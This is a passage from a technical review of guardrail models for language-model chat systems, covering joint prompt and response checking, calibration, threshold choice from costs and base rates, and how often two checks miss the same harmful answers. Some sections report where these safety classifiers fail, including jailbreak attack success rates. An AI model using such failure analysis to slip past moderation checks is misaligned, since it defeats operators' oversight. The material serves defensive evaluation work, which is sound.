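| Responses, overall | 77.31 | 76.56 |
| Prompts, text | 77.76 | 78.74 |
| Prompts, harmful images | 65.52 | 70.93 |
| Prompts, second image set | 82.41 | 86.47 |
| Prompts, overall | 75.91 | 78.71 |

ResponseGuard scored slightly higher on responses but trailed by a larger margin on prompts, with most of the loss on images. Its lead on text responses depends on Na's averaging, which gives larger test sets more weight. ResponseGuard scored higher on the two largest, SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, and lower on the other three. If all five count equally, both models average 81.3.

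Na attributes the image gap mainly to the components that process images, which training left unchanged in both models. Na also argues that the written reasoning matters little, because only 2.5% of GuardReasoner-VL's verdicts on text changed when it wrote new reasoning for the same inputs. But the models also differ in their underlying language model and training objective, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

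ResponseGuard does not test joint training, because Na did not train separate versions for prompts and responses. But it suggests that the best design may differ between the two checks. ResponseGuard takes 68 milliseconds per verdict, while the reasoning model takes about 10 seconds. That delay is a much bigger problem when the guardrail has to check an answer sentence by sentence. Na proposes using the reasoning model once, on a prompt whose intent is unclear, and the fast model on the response. An operator who followed this advice would need two models even if joint training did no harm.

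### Does a small model run out of capacity?

If the two tasks compete for a model's capacity, training on both should hurt small models most. Na trained two versions of another guardrail, SmolGuard, with the same method. The version with 2 billion parameters scored 78.0 on text prompts and 78.6 on text responses, while the one with 500 million scored 74.3 and 77.7. The smaller model therefore scored almost four points lower on prompts but only about one point lower on responses.

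Another family of small models did worse on responses than on prompts. In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) trained encoders with 145 to 209 million parameters on up to six kinds of label at once, including safety, attack type and personal data. They expected this to encourage features that several tasks could share. The two smallest models scored 80.2 on Aegis 2.0 prompts, close to WildGuard's 81.5, but only 74.4 and 75.7 on Aegis 2.0 responses, well below WildGuard's 82.7.

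Minko and colleagues attribute the weaker response scores to the limits of compact encoders, such as how much text they can process at once. If that is right, a small encoder trained only on responses would have the same weakness, but the team didn't train one.

GLiGuard, the small encoder from Zaratiana and colleagues, did not have this weakness. It was trained on WildGuard's data and came within 0.3 points of WildGuard's average on prompts and beat it on responses, although WildGuard is 23 times its size.

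Limited capacity therefore doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to using one model for both tasks, at least on these benchmarks. Small joint models sometimes fall behind on one task, but which task varies, and GLiGuard didn't fall behind on either. A more direct test would be to train single-task and joint models at several sizes and check whether the gap between them widens as the models get smaller.

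### The same case in different formats

The idea of shared features implies that a jointly trained model will represent a harmful request and a harmful answer to it in similar ways. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, tested something close to this. (The method has no connection with O'Neill and colleagues' merged models, which are also called UniGuard.)

They started from the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Gen, whose developers had already trained it on prompts and responses. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and presented them in up to five formats:

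- a user's prompt
- a system's response
- a longer conversation
- a log of the steps taken by an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks
- a log of several agents working together

A language model wrote the conversations and logs. Only 496 cases had a response, and agent logs made up about 70% of the resulting 8,482 texts.

To see how the model represents a case, the team compared the vectors it produced for each text and found each text's closest match. Before the new training, the closest match came from the same case only 3.0% of the time, compared with about 1% for random guessing. The model could classify prompts and responses well without producing similar vectors for different versions of a case.

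This result is weaker evidence about prompts and responses than it may seem, because the test mixed all five formats and Qwen3Guard's developers had not built it for agent logs. Pham and colleagues also do not report how often a prompt matched its own response. Still, the low figure means that training on both tasks is not enough to give a model one general representation of each case.

#### Pulling matching texts together

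Pham and colleagues' training method adds two terms to the usual classification error. The first is a contrastive loss, which pulls matching texts together and pushes others apart. For text i and a matching text m, it is

−log [exp(sim(i, m)/τ) / Σ_a exp(sim(i, a)/τ)]

where sim measures how similar two vectors are, τ is a constant set to 0.07, and the sum runs over all the texts being compared with i. The loss is small when i is much more similar to m than to the rest.

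Two texts match only if they come from the same case and have the same safety label. For a shared guardrail, this means the method pulls a harmful request and a harmful answer together but pushes the request away from its refusal, which has a different label.

After training with the contrastive loss, the nearest text came from the same case 43.1% of the time, compared with 18.1% without it.

The team then tested the model on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats. ATBench contains agent logs laid out differently from those in training. PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench supply a written policy the model has to apply. The table gives F1 scores and includes two specialised 4-billion-parameter models.

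| Model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, before training | 9.83 | 4.26 | 56.67 | 23.59 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the five formats | 46.67 | 55.02 | 65.50 | 55.73 |
| UNIGUARD, full method | 66.40 | 64.78 | 74.93 | 68.70 |
| AgentDoG (agent logs) | 71.10 | 60.64 | 65.92 | 65.89 |
| PolicyGuard (policy violations) | 7.05 | 87.59 | 72.00 | 55.55 |

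The full method gained 45.12 points on average. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same texts accounts for about 32 of those points, and the two added terms account for the other 13. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the model examples in more formats. As with WildGuard, the additional data seems to have mattered more than the features the tasks share.

Each specialist beat UNIGUARD on the benchmark closest to its purpose, with PolicyGuard ahead by almost 23 points. But PolicyGuard failed almost completely on ATBench. An operator who needs to check only one format may therefore do better with a specialist, although the specialists here are also several times larger.

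Training a 0.6-billion-parameter model on three more formats barely reduced its performance on the original two. Average F1 fell by 0.36 points across four prompt benchmarks and 0.34 across four response benchmarks, or 0.35 overall. The largest fall on any benchmark was about one point. Versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters did only slightly better on the unfamiliar formats, which is further evidence that capacity was not the limit.

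#### Removing the prompts or the responses

Pham and colleagues also repeated the training, leaving out one format each time. Average F1 on the three unfamiliar benchmarks fell by 0.15 points without the prompts, 0.24 without the responses, and 3.17 without the single-agent logs.

These results can't show whether training on prompts helps the model check responses, or whether training on responses helps it check prompts. The team scored the reduced models only on agent logs and policy tasks, not on ordinary prompts or responses. The starting model had also already learned both tasks, so leaving out 1,000 prompts or 496 responses removed very little of its training on either.

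### Calibration

Besides choosing the right label, a guardrail model should give a useful estimate of how likely it is to be right. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right on 90% of the texts where its confidence is 90%. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this, with zero being the best score. It groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight.

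The second term that Pham and colleagues add to the training error targets calibration. Let c be the model's confidence in its verdict on a text, and r the average probability it gives to the correct label on matching texts in other formats. The penalty is

0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)²

If the model is 95% confident about a text but r is 0.60, the penalty is 0.018. If the model is 60% confident and r is 0.95, the penalty is 0.009. The team penalized overconfidence more heavily because a person can review an uncertain verdict, but a confident mistake passes without review.

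On the three unfamiliar benchmarks, this training reduced ECE from an average of 43.4 points to 7.9. Without the calibration term, ECE was about 30, although F1 hardly changed. Temperature scaling, a common method that adjusts all of a finished model's confidence scores by a single number, reduced ECE only to 18.5.

The original model was already fairly well calibrated on ordinary prompts and responses, and the new training made little difference. Before and after it, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was about 6 points on the four prompt benchmarks and 7 on the four response benchmarks, so one shared model can be about equally well calibrated on both tasks. ECE varied more between datasets, from about 2 points on BeaverTails to 9 on SafeRLHF before the new training.

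How a model produces its verdict also affects its calibration. Na measured an expected calibration error of 4.3% for ResponseGuard, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. For the reasoning model, 99.8% of scores were almost exactly 0 or 1, so adjusting its threshold would change few verdicts on either prompts or responses.

Calibration matters most when an operator wants the guardrail to decide clear cases and pass uncertain ones to a person or a larger model. Pham and colleagues chose a confidence threshold at which the model would decide at least 80% of their development cases. On the three unfamiliar benchmarks, the calibrated model still decided 76% of cases on average, while the version without the calibration term decided only 39% and would have sent the rest for review. However, that version was more accurate on the cases it decided, with an F1 of 87.5 against 75.0 on ATBench.

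## Can both checks use the same policy and threshold?

Two checks that share weights can use different thresholds because the operator's software compares the score with the threshold. In *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j*, Eisele (2026) builds a small service that calls Shieldstral before and after generation and keeps the policies and thresholds in its configuration. Mistral advises customers of its moderation service to set their own thresholds on the raw scores if they have a particular aim, such as fewer false positives.

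Choosing a threshold is harder than changing one, because the choice depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, how common harmful content is, and what the score means.

### What each mistake costs

Wrongly blocking either a prompt or a response denies the user help. Wrongly blocking a response is somewhat worse, because the main model has already produced an answer that the operator paid for and the user waited for.

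The difference is much larger for missed harm. If the prompt check misses a harmful request, the main model may still refuse it and the response check may still catch a harmful answer, but the user will read any harmful answer that the response check misses.

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur et al., 2025) argues that reducing missed harm always means blocking more safe content, adding delay or making answers less useful. That seems too strong for guardrails in general, since a more accurate model can miss less harm and also block less safe content. But it does hold when only a model's threshold changes. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful texts only by flagging more texts overall, and some of the extra ones will usually be harmless.

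### From costs to a threshold

The earlier rule for when to block a prompt extends to both checks. Let p be the probability that a text is harmful, C_fp the cost of flagging a harmless text and C_fn the cost of passing a harmful one. Flagging costs (1 − p) × C_fp on average and passing costs p × C_fn, so flagging is cheaper when

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

A threshold of 0.5, Shieldstral's default, is therefore right only if the two mistakes cost the same.

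For illustration, suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrongly blocked prompt, 1.2 for a wrongly blocked response and 100 for a harmful answer that reaches the user. Suppose also that the main model gives a harmful answer to one in ten harmful requests, and the response check misses one in ten of those answers. Then only 1% of the harmful prompts that the prompt check misses lead to a harmful answer reaching the user, so the average penalty for missing one is 1.

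| Check | C_fp | C_fn | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt check, followed by a response check | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Prompt check alone | 1 | 10 | 0.09 |
| Response check | 1.2 | 100 | 0.012 |

With both checks running, the prompt threshold is 0.50, about 40 times the response threshold. Removing the response check would lower the prompt threshold to 0.09, so an operator can't set either threshold without knowing what the other check does.

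### Precision when harm is rare

The formula works only if p is a real probability, and that probability depends on how common harm is. Suppose a service handles one million exchanges, and both checks have a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. Each check runs on every exchange, regardless of the other's result. The base rates here are illustrative, and real ones vary between products.

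| | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10,000 (1%) | 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Harmful and flagged | 9,000 | 900 |
| Harmless and flagged | 19,800 | 19,980 |
| Precision | 31% | 4.3% |

The same error rates give very different precision for prompts and responses. To reach 31% precision with the same recall, the response check could wrongly flag only about 1,980 of the 999,000 harmless responses, a false positive rate of about 0.2%.

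Few guardrails are likely to keep a recall of 90% at such a low false positive rate. Na found that GuardReasoner-VL, whose scores are almost all 0 or 1, kept only about a tenth of its recall at a rate of 1%.

The two checks don't necessarily need the same precision, though. With the invented values for harm and loss, the response check prevents 90,000 units of harm and causes about 24,000 units of loss, so it is worth running even at 4.3% precision. The prompt check prevents 9,000 units of harm and causes 19,800 units of loss, so it needs a higher threshold despite its 31% precision. These figures leave out the computing saved by blocking prompts early. Precision matters more if people review every flagged text, because at 4.3% they would read about 22 harmless answers for each harmful one.

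### What a score of 0.9 means

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, present a guardrail model, LLaDA-Guard, whose scores make the role of the base rate explicit. Instead of predicting a label, the model estimates how likely the text would be if it were unsafe and how likely it would be if it were safe. The score s is the logarithm of the ratio of the two. To turn s into a probability, the team assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If the share of harmful texts is really π, Bayes' rule gives

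log odds of harm = s + log(π / (1 − π))

If a text is nine times as likely to occur among unsafe texts as among safe ones, the probability that it is harmful depends on how common harmful texts are. That probability is 90% if half of all texts are harmful, about 8% if 1% are, and about 0.9% if 0.1% are. A model trained on a balanced dataset can therefore greatly overestimate the risk in live traffic, and more so for responses than for prompts.

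The base rates and the costs have opposite effects on the raw thresholds here. With the invented costs and illustrative base rates, the probability threshold of 0.50 for prompts corresponds to an uncorrected score of 0.99, and the threshold of 0.012 for responses corresponds to 0.92. Very different probability thresholds can therefore correspond to similar raw scores. One raw threshold might work tolerably for both checks, but only by coincidence, and a change in traffic could make it stop working.

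### Strict and loose modes

A probability threshold sets how likely a policy violation must be, by the model's estimate, for a text to be flagged. Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes instead change the policy, since strict mode counts "controversial" texts as unsafe and loose mode counts them as safe. The table gives some of the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*'s F1 scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

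| Benchmark | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, prompts | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation, prompts | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis, prompts | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| WildGuardTest, prompts | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| SafeRLHF, responses | 70.5 | 64.2 |
| XSTest, responses | 92.1 | 93.7 |
| WildGuardTest, responses | 78.9 | 77.3 |

On prompts, the mode changes F1 by up to 15 points, and the better mode depends on the dataset. On responses, the largest change is about six points.

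The Qwen team's average of 90.0 for prompts uses whichever mode did better on each benchmark. With either mode fixed, the average is about 86. For responses, the same choice raises the average only from 83.6 in strict mode to 83.9. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) objects to this kind of tuning because the dataset a request resembles is unknown in deployment. It found that separate thresholds for each benchmark raised average F1 by about three points. The paper used one rule throughout, but the settings for that rule were chosen on the same benchmarks, so its scores may also be slightly too high.

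#### How the Qwen team built the "controversial" label

Few texts in the training data had a controversial label to begin with, so the team created more in these steps:

1. They split the training data into two halves.
2. On the first half, they trained two models with different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, so that one model tended to predict "unsafe" and the other "safe".
3. Both models labelled the second half. Where their predictions conflicted, the text became controversial.
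4. The team swapped the halves and repeated the process.
5. They then used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as a teacher to correct labelling errors.

The label therefore marks texts whose verdict changed with the training mix. This is only a proxy for disagreement between reasonable policies, but it seems useful. A 4-billion-parameter version scored 71.1 on ToxicChat and 86.1 on Aegis without the label, compared with 80.9 and 90.9 for the better mode with the label.

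#### One switch, two effects

A mode can suit one check but not the other. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompt-response pairs, each graded as benign or as low, moderate, high or extreme risk. These grades let them move the line between safe and unsafe and rescore the same model. The table gives Qwen3Guard's F1 in each mode.

| Lowest grade counted as harmful | Prompts, strict | Prompts, loose | Responses, strict | Responses, loose |
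|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 82.6 | 58.0 | 69.0 | 70.6 |
| Moderate | 71.4 | 64.7 | 79.4 | 82.2 |
| High | 54.8 | 66.7 | 77.5 | 80.7 |

For prompts, strict mode was better under the two stricter policies, and loose mode was better under the most permissive one. For responses, loose mode was slightly better under all three. By these results, an operator with a strict policy should run the prompt check in strict mode and the response check in loose mode. But the response margins are only two or three points, and nearly half the responses come from SafeRLHF, where strict mode did better in the Qwen team's own test.

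### Rules for requesting, depicting and supplying

The two checks may also need differently worded rules, because a text can request harmful material, depict it or supply it. Ding and colleagues wrote separate scoring guides for this reason, one for the intent of a prompt and one for the harm a response does. In the prompt guide, a request for complete instructions for committing violence gets the highest grade. A response that supplies those instructions isn't a request, so a model that applied the prompt wording literally would miss the harm.

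Self-harm is a good test because the most important cases fall between ordinary categories. The table shows the result of applying Llama Guard's and Qwen3Guard's published self-harm rules as literally as possible.

| Text | Llama Guard | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|
| A user says they want to die | No violation | No violation |
| A user asks for methods | Unclear, since the question enables nothing by itself | Violation, as an attempt to draw out an unsafe answer |
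| An answer describes methods | Violation | Violation |
| A kind answer to a user at risk, with no link to health resources | Violation | No violation |
| A story in which a character dies by suicide, with no method described | No violation | No violation |

Blocking the first message would leave a distressed person with an error notice. An operator would do better to let the message through and require the answer to point to help, which only the response check can verify. One policy rule can't easily cover both checks. For the prompt check, the rule could prohibit requests for methods. For the response check, it could prohibit supplying them and also require health resources whenever the user seems to be at risk.

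This split is easy to set up with a model that reads its policy at run time. Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0*, suggests "Is this prompt unsafe?" and "Is this response unsafe?" as separate questions. It also recommends one policy per question, so the two response rules on self-harm would take two calls. There is little published testing of any of this. For example, Ding and colleagues' test set has no self-harm category.

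### How well the scores match reality

The cost formula assumes calibrated scores, and published measurements suggest that few guardrails have them. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guardrail models, six of which check both prompts and responses. The table gives the averages for those six, in percentage points, before and after two correction methods. A lower ECE means better calibration.

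| Model | Prompts: original | Temperature | Contextual | Responses: original | Temperature | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 |
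| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 |

Guardrail models are not consistently better calibrated on either task. Llama Guard has a lower average calibration error on responses, while Llama Guard 3 has a lower one on prompts. The error also varies widely between datasets. WildGuard's error on prompts ranges from 4.4 on SimpleSafetyTests to 33.8 on OpenAI's moderation data.

Guardrail models tend to be overconfident. Most predictions from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%. Under jailbreak attacks, calibration errors were generally larger for prompts than for responses. WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8 on attack prompts but had a calibration error of 34.9, so a model that classifies prompts well may still give unusable probabilities.

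Newer models are better calibrated. Lek and colleagues report an ECE of 8.8 for LLaDA-Guard and 13.8 for Qwen3Guard, but they don't separate prompt checks from response checks. In Pham and colleagues' tests, the smallest Qwen3Guard was fairly well calibrated on both ordinary prompts and responses.

Liu and colleagues also found that an unsafe prompt can lower the safety score of a harmless response. They replaced the response with a single space, which is harmless after any prompt. Llama Guard 3 gave it an average 63% probability of being safe after safe prompts, but only 16% after unsafe ones. An operator choosing a response threshold should therefore include refusals of harmful requests in the test data, or the check may block many such refusals.

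### Two ways to correct the scores

The single number in temperature scaling, T, divides the model's raw outputs before they become probabilities. If d is the raw output for "unsafe" minus the one for "safe", the corrected score is

1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

With d = 3, the original score is 0.95, and a T of 2 lowers it to 0.82. The developer picks the T that makes the correct labels in a held-out set most probable. Scaling keeps the texts in the same order and leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't correct an overall bias towards "safe" or "unsafe".

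Contextual calibration is meant to correct that lean and needs no labeled data. The developer gives the model an input with no content, such as a space, then divides each label's probability on a real text by its probability on the empty input and rescales the results to add up to 1. Llama Guard 3 gives an empty prompt a 90.5% probability of being safe, so the correction lowers a prompt's probability of being safe from 80% to about 30%.

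The correction is even larger for responses. Llama Guard 3 gives an empty exchange a 98.8% probability of being safe, so the same 80% probability of being safe drops to about 5% after correction. This probably explains why contextual calibration raised the model's response error from 24.0 to 30.6. Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration suits prompts and temperature scaling suits responses, though WildGuard is an exception on prompts and the gains are mostly small.

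The test also put temperature scaling at a disadvantage, because the team fitted T on XSTest and used it on all the other datasets. On XSTest itself, Llama Guard's error on prompts fell from 20.5 to 9.4. An operator who fits T on labelled data from the same source as the text being checked might see a larger improvement than the table's averages show.

### Setting each threshold on its own data

Thresholds transfer badly between datasets, even within one task. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested jailbreak detectors that read a chat model's internal signals. Thresholds set to flag 5% of harmless prompts in a curated collection flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users. Thresholds transferred more reliably between two collections of real users' prompts. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), calibrated image-and-text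 classifiers with a 5% target had actual rates of 17% to 20% on a different benchmark. Moving a threshold from one check to the other can be worse, as when Mishra and colleagues' Llama Guard flagged almost everything once the response was removed from its input.

An operator can calibrate a shared model for each check as follows:

1. Collect prompts from the product's own users and responses from the system now in service, and label each set under its own rules.
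2. Label extra texts with high scores, since 10,000 random responses would contain only about ten harmful ones at a base rate of 0.1%. Then weight the sample back to the real mix. If the team labelled every high-scoring text but only one in 100 of the others, each of the others counts 100 times.
3. Fit a separate correction for prompts and responses.
4. Set each threshold from the costs of that check's mistakes, or from the share of harmless texts the operator can accept flagging.
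5. Test both thresholds on new data.

The response check needs far more data. At a false positive rate of 0.2%, 200 harmless responses produce an average of 0.4 wrong flags, which is too few to measure the rate. It takes about 50,000 harmless responses to get 100 wrong flags.

Choosing the threshold that scores best on a small validation set is risky. When Ding and colleagues adjusted WildGuard's response threshold this way for their moderate policy, its F1 on the test set fell from 77.5 to 54.6. A model that flagged every response in that test would also get 54.6, so the new threshold was probably below every score WildGuard gave the responses.

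The results can still be easy to read when the two checks use different thresholds. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) combines several prompt classifiers by subtracting each one's threshold from its score and adding 0.5. An operator could do the same for the two checks, so that both flag anything above 0.5. With raw thresholds of 0.99 for prompts and 0.92 for responses, a score of 0.95 would become 0.46 for a prompt and 0.53 for a response.

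Replacing the main model mostly affects the response check. When Liu and colleagues tested WildGuard on ten chat models' answers to attack prompts, its calibration error ranged from 9.2 for Qwen to 37.3 for Koala. The prompt threshold may still need to change, because missing a harmful prompt matters more if the new model refuses less often.

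## Do two checks by the same model miss the same things?

A second check adds protection only if it stops harmful responses to prompts that the first check let through. Artificial Analysis describes the two checks as intended to catch different failures, but it tested guardrail models only on prompts, so its benchmark can't show whether they do. If a shared model makes the same mistake on a prompt and on the response to it, running both checks gives little more protection than running one.

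### The chance that both checks fail

Consider only the exchanges in which the main model would give a harmful answer. Let m1 be the share of these that the prompt check lets through and m2 the share that the response check lets through. Here the prompt check "misses" whenever it fails to stop a harmful answer, even if the prompt itself was harmless, as in the tiger example. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula for how often two checkers make the same mistake. In this notation it is

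m1·m2 + ρ√(m1(1 − m1) · m2(1 − m2))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first part is the miss rate of two independent checks, and the second part is the extra amount due to overlap.

If each check misses 10% of harmful answers, the two together miss 1% when their errors are independent and 5.5% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The response check catches 90% of what the prompt check lets through in the first case, but only 45% in the second.

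The rate at which both checks miss cannot exceed the lower of their individual miss rates. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two checks with error rates of 10% and 5%. Both fail together 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and at most 5% of the time if they are not. Two pairs of checks with identical benchmark scores could therefore differ tenfold in how much harm they let through.

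But overlap reduces the number of harmless exchanges that are blocked. An exchange is blocked if either check flags it, so the share of harmless exchanges blocked is the sum of the two false positive rates minus the share that both checks flag. If each check has a 2% false positive rate, independent checks block 3.96% of harmless exchanges, while fully overlapping ones block 2%.

| Correlation | Harmful answers that pass both checks (10% misses each) | Harmless exchanges blocked (2% false positives each) |
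|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 2.0% |

The correlation between two checks' misses can differ from the correlation between their false positives. Ideally, an operator would have two checks that produce false positives on the same exchanges but miss different harmful ones.

### Common weights and new evidence

A shared model's errors on prompts and responses will probably overlap. If its policy doesn't cover a certain kind of fraud, the model will pass both a request for instructions and the response that gives them. If the model never learned a slang name for a drug, it may fail to recognise the name in either the prompt or the response. A wrong label in the training data can also affect both checks, because they use the same weights.

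But some flaws affect only one check. In some training sets, for example, refusals are linked to harmless labels, which weakens the response check but not the prompt check. This raises m2 without necessarily raising the correlation.

The response check can also repeat the prompt check's mistakes if it pays too little attention to the response, because it is then close to a second prompt check. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports this problem in the first version of its output guard, which handled only 13.9% of matched pairs correctly. Each pair had the same prompt with one safe and one unsafe answer. The paper attributes the result to the training data, in which 98% of the unsafe answers were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well by judging the prompt.

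To correct this, the team trained the guard further on 106,043 responses built around its own errors. About half of the unsafe responses turned harmful partway through. Averaging the weights of the original and corrected versions raised the mean F1 on six benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6 and removed 38% of the false positives. Since this guard checks only outputs, the problem can't have come from sharing weights with a prompt check, so an operator with separate models could have it too.

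The main argument that the two checks miss different things is that the response check has evidence the prompt check lacked. A request disguised as fiction may look harmless, while the answer contains a plain list of steps. In Mishra and colleagues' test, the unmodified WildGuard predicted harmful answers far better when it could read them, but this doesn't show that it improved on the exchanges where a prompt check would have failed.

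In individual cases, a model's check of the answer can either correct its mistake on the prompt or repeat it. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested one model, Jev, on both prompts and answers. Jev returns a probability for any yes/no question a developer writes. It gave the harmless question "What is suicide?" a harm score of 0.59 but gave the answer only 0.03, so checking the answer corrected the mistake. A question about how best to choke an opponent in judo scored 0.88 and its answer scored 0.80, so the same misunderstanding seems to have affected both checks.

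### Working out the overlap from published counts

No published study seems designed to measure how much the errors of a shared guardrail's two checks overlap. The closest is *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026), which placed one fixed filter on the prompt, the response or both, and counted the harmful answers that reached users. The paper doesn't calculate a correlation, but readers can calculate one from its counts because all three arrangements used the same exchanges.

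The first test used Microsoft's moderation service on 1,250 conversations. People wrote the prompts and labelled the conversations, and GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 supplied the answers. The second test used a small public filter on 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, with answers from GPT-5 and labels from language models.

| | Microsoft's filter | ToxicChat filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers with no filter | 46 | 75 |
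| Prompt check misses | 16 | 16 |
| Response check misses | 30 | 35 |
| Both miss | 12 | 11 |
| Both would miss if errors were independent | 10.4 | 7.5 |
| Correlation | 0.15 | 0.23 |

In both tests, the number of shared misses was higher than it would be if the checks were independent, but well below the maximum of 16. On ToxicChat, the response check caught 53% of all harmful answers but only 5 of the 16 (31%) that the prompt check had let through, so its overall recall overstated what it added to the pipeline.

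The numbers are very small. The first result could easily come from independent errors, and the second is borderline. Hu and colleagues note that both filters suit short, prompt-like text, which may explain why the response checks missed so much. About half of the ToxicChat prompts came from the data used to train the public filter, which may have helped its prompt check.

The two checks' false alarms overlapped more on ToxicChat than in the test with Microsoft's filter. With Microsoft's filter, the prompt check blocked 41 exchanges that began with a safe prompt and the response check blocked 26, with only two in common. On ToxicChat, the figures were 110 and 81, with 21 in common. If the checks had been independent, they would have had about two in common on ToxicChat, given its roughly 5,000 safe prompts. Hu and colleagues count any block after a safe prompt as a false alarm, even if the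 answer was harmful, so a few of these blocks may have been correct.

A second check looks less worthwhile on live traffic. Hu and colleagues replayed 150,454 real inputs through the response check alone and through both checks. Their reported rates imply that adding the prompt check prevented only about two of roughly 120 harmful answers and blocked about 38 more safe prompts. On the two test sets, the prompt check had prevented more than half of the harmful answers that the response check missed.

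Automatic graders labeled the live traffic, and privacy rules prevented people from checking the labels. When fewer than one answer in 1,000 is harmful, the graders' false alarms could make up much of the count of harmful answers, and no check would remove those. The test sets also contain far more harmful prompts than ordinary traffic does, which gives a prompt check more to catch. The benefit in live use could be well above two answers in 120, but the benchmark figures are probably too optimistic.

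Hu and colleagues also tested a second check on responses. When the filter flagged an answer, a language model rewrote it and the same filter checked the new version. With Microsoft's filter, this turned 117 of the 120 blocked answers into ones that people judged safe and relevant, which made false alarms less disruptive. But the same 30 harmful answers still reached users, because the filter had never flagged them for rewriting.

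### A second check against a better threshold

Cognetti and Krishnamachari measured more directly how much a response check adds, though their design was limited. They had Jev score 970 prompts, of which 720 were harmful. The system blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more and answered those below 0.3 without further checks. For the prompts in between, Jev also scored the answer.

Only 79 answers went to this second check. It reduced the share of harmful prompts that received an answer from 6.5% to 5.6%, but raised the share of benign prompts that were refused from 1.6% to 4.0%. One of the researchers read the 13 answers it blocked and judged seven harmful and six safe.

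A single prompt check with a threshold of 0.765 did better. It refused the same share of benign prompts, 4.0%, but only 4.6% of harmful prompts received an answer. With all the thresholds of the two-check design retuned, 3.9% of harmful prompts received an answer. That small advantage disappeared when the researchers chose thresholds on 60% of the data and tested them on the rest. In that test, the best two-check settings never used the second check.

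This is weak evidence against response checks in general. Jev was given the answers without the prompts, which removes context that many answers need, and it reviewed only 8% of the exchanges. The study also treats any answer to a harmful prompt as a failure, so even a safe and useful answer counts as a miss. The comparison is still a good one, because adding a check always gives the system another chance to block something, and an operator could get some of the same benefit by lowering the existing check's threshold.

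### WildGuard's simulated deployment

In 2024, Rao and colleagues tested WildGuard on both the prompts and the answers in a chat system. They sent 2,000 harmful and 250 benign jailbreak-style prompts to Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model with little resistance to such attacks. If the guardrail flagged the prompt or the answer, the system replaced the answer with a refusal. GPT-4 then judged whether each final answer complied or refused.

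| Filter | Attack success | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 0.0% |
| WildGuard | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.1% | 0.8% |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 12.4% | 16.0% |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 32.7% | 3.6% |
| MD-Judge, response check only | 25.7% | 4.4% |

WildGuard was the best of the five on both measures, but it had an advantage because Rao and colleagues made its disguised training prompts with the same method used to make the test prompts. The 0.4% refusal rate is one prompt out of 250, so the true rate could plausibly be 2%.

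The table has no results for WildGuard's prompt check or response check alone, so it can't show how much the second check added. About 3% of the attacks that would have succeeded still got through. Two independent checks that each miss 17% would produce that figure, but so would a prompt check that misses 3% followed by a response check that catches none of those. MD-Judge can't show which explanation is right, because it is a different model with different training data.

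Even when the main model does some of the refusing, the total number of refusals can hide how much each part contributes. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), which counts a guardrail's blocks separately from the main model's own refusals, describes a pipeline whose total stayed nearly the same while almost all the refusing shifted from the main model to the guardrail.

A simple test could show whether WildGuard's two checks miss the same harmful answers. The researchers would generate an answer to every prompt, including those the prompt check blocks, and run both checks on every exchange. They would then count the harmful answers caught by both checks, by only one and by neither. They could do this offline, so no user would see the harmful answers.

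#### Overlap with the main model

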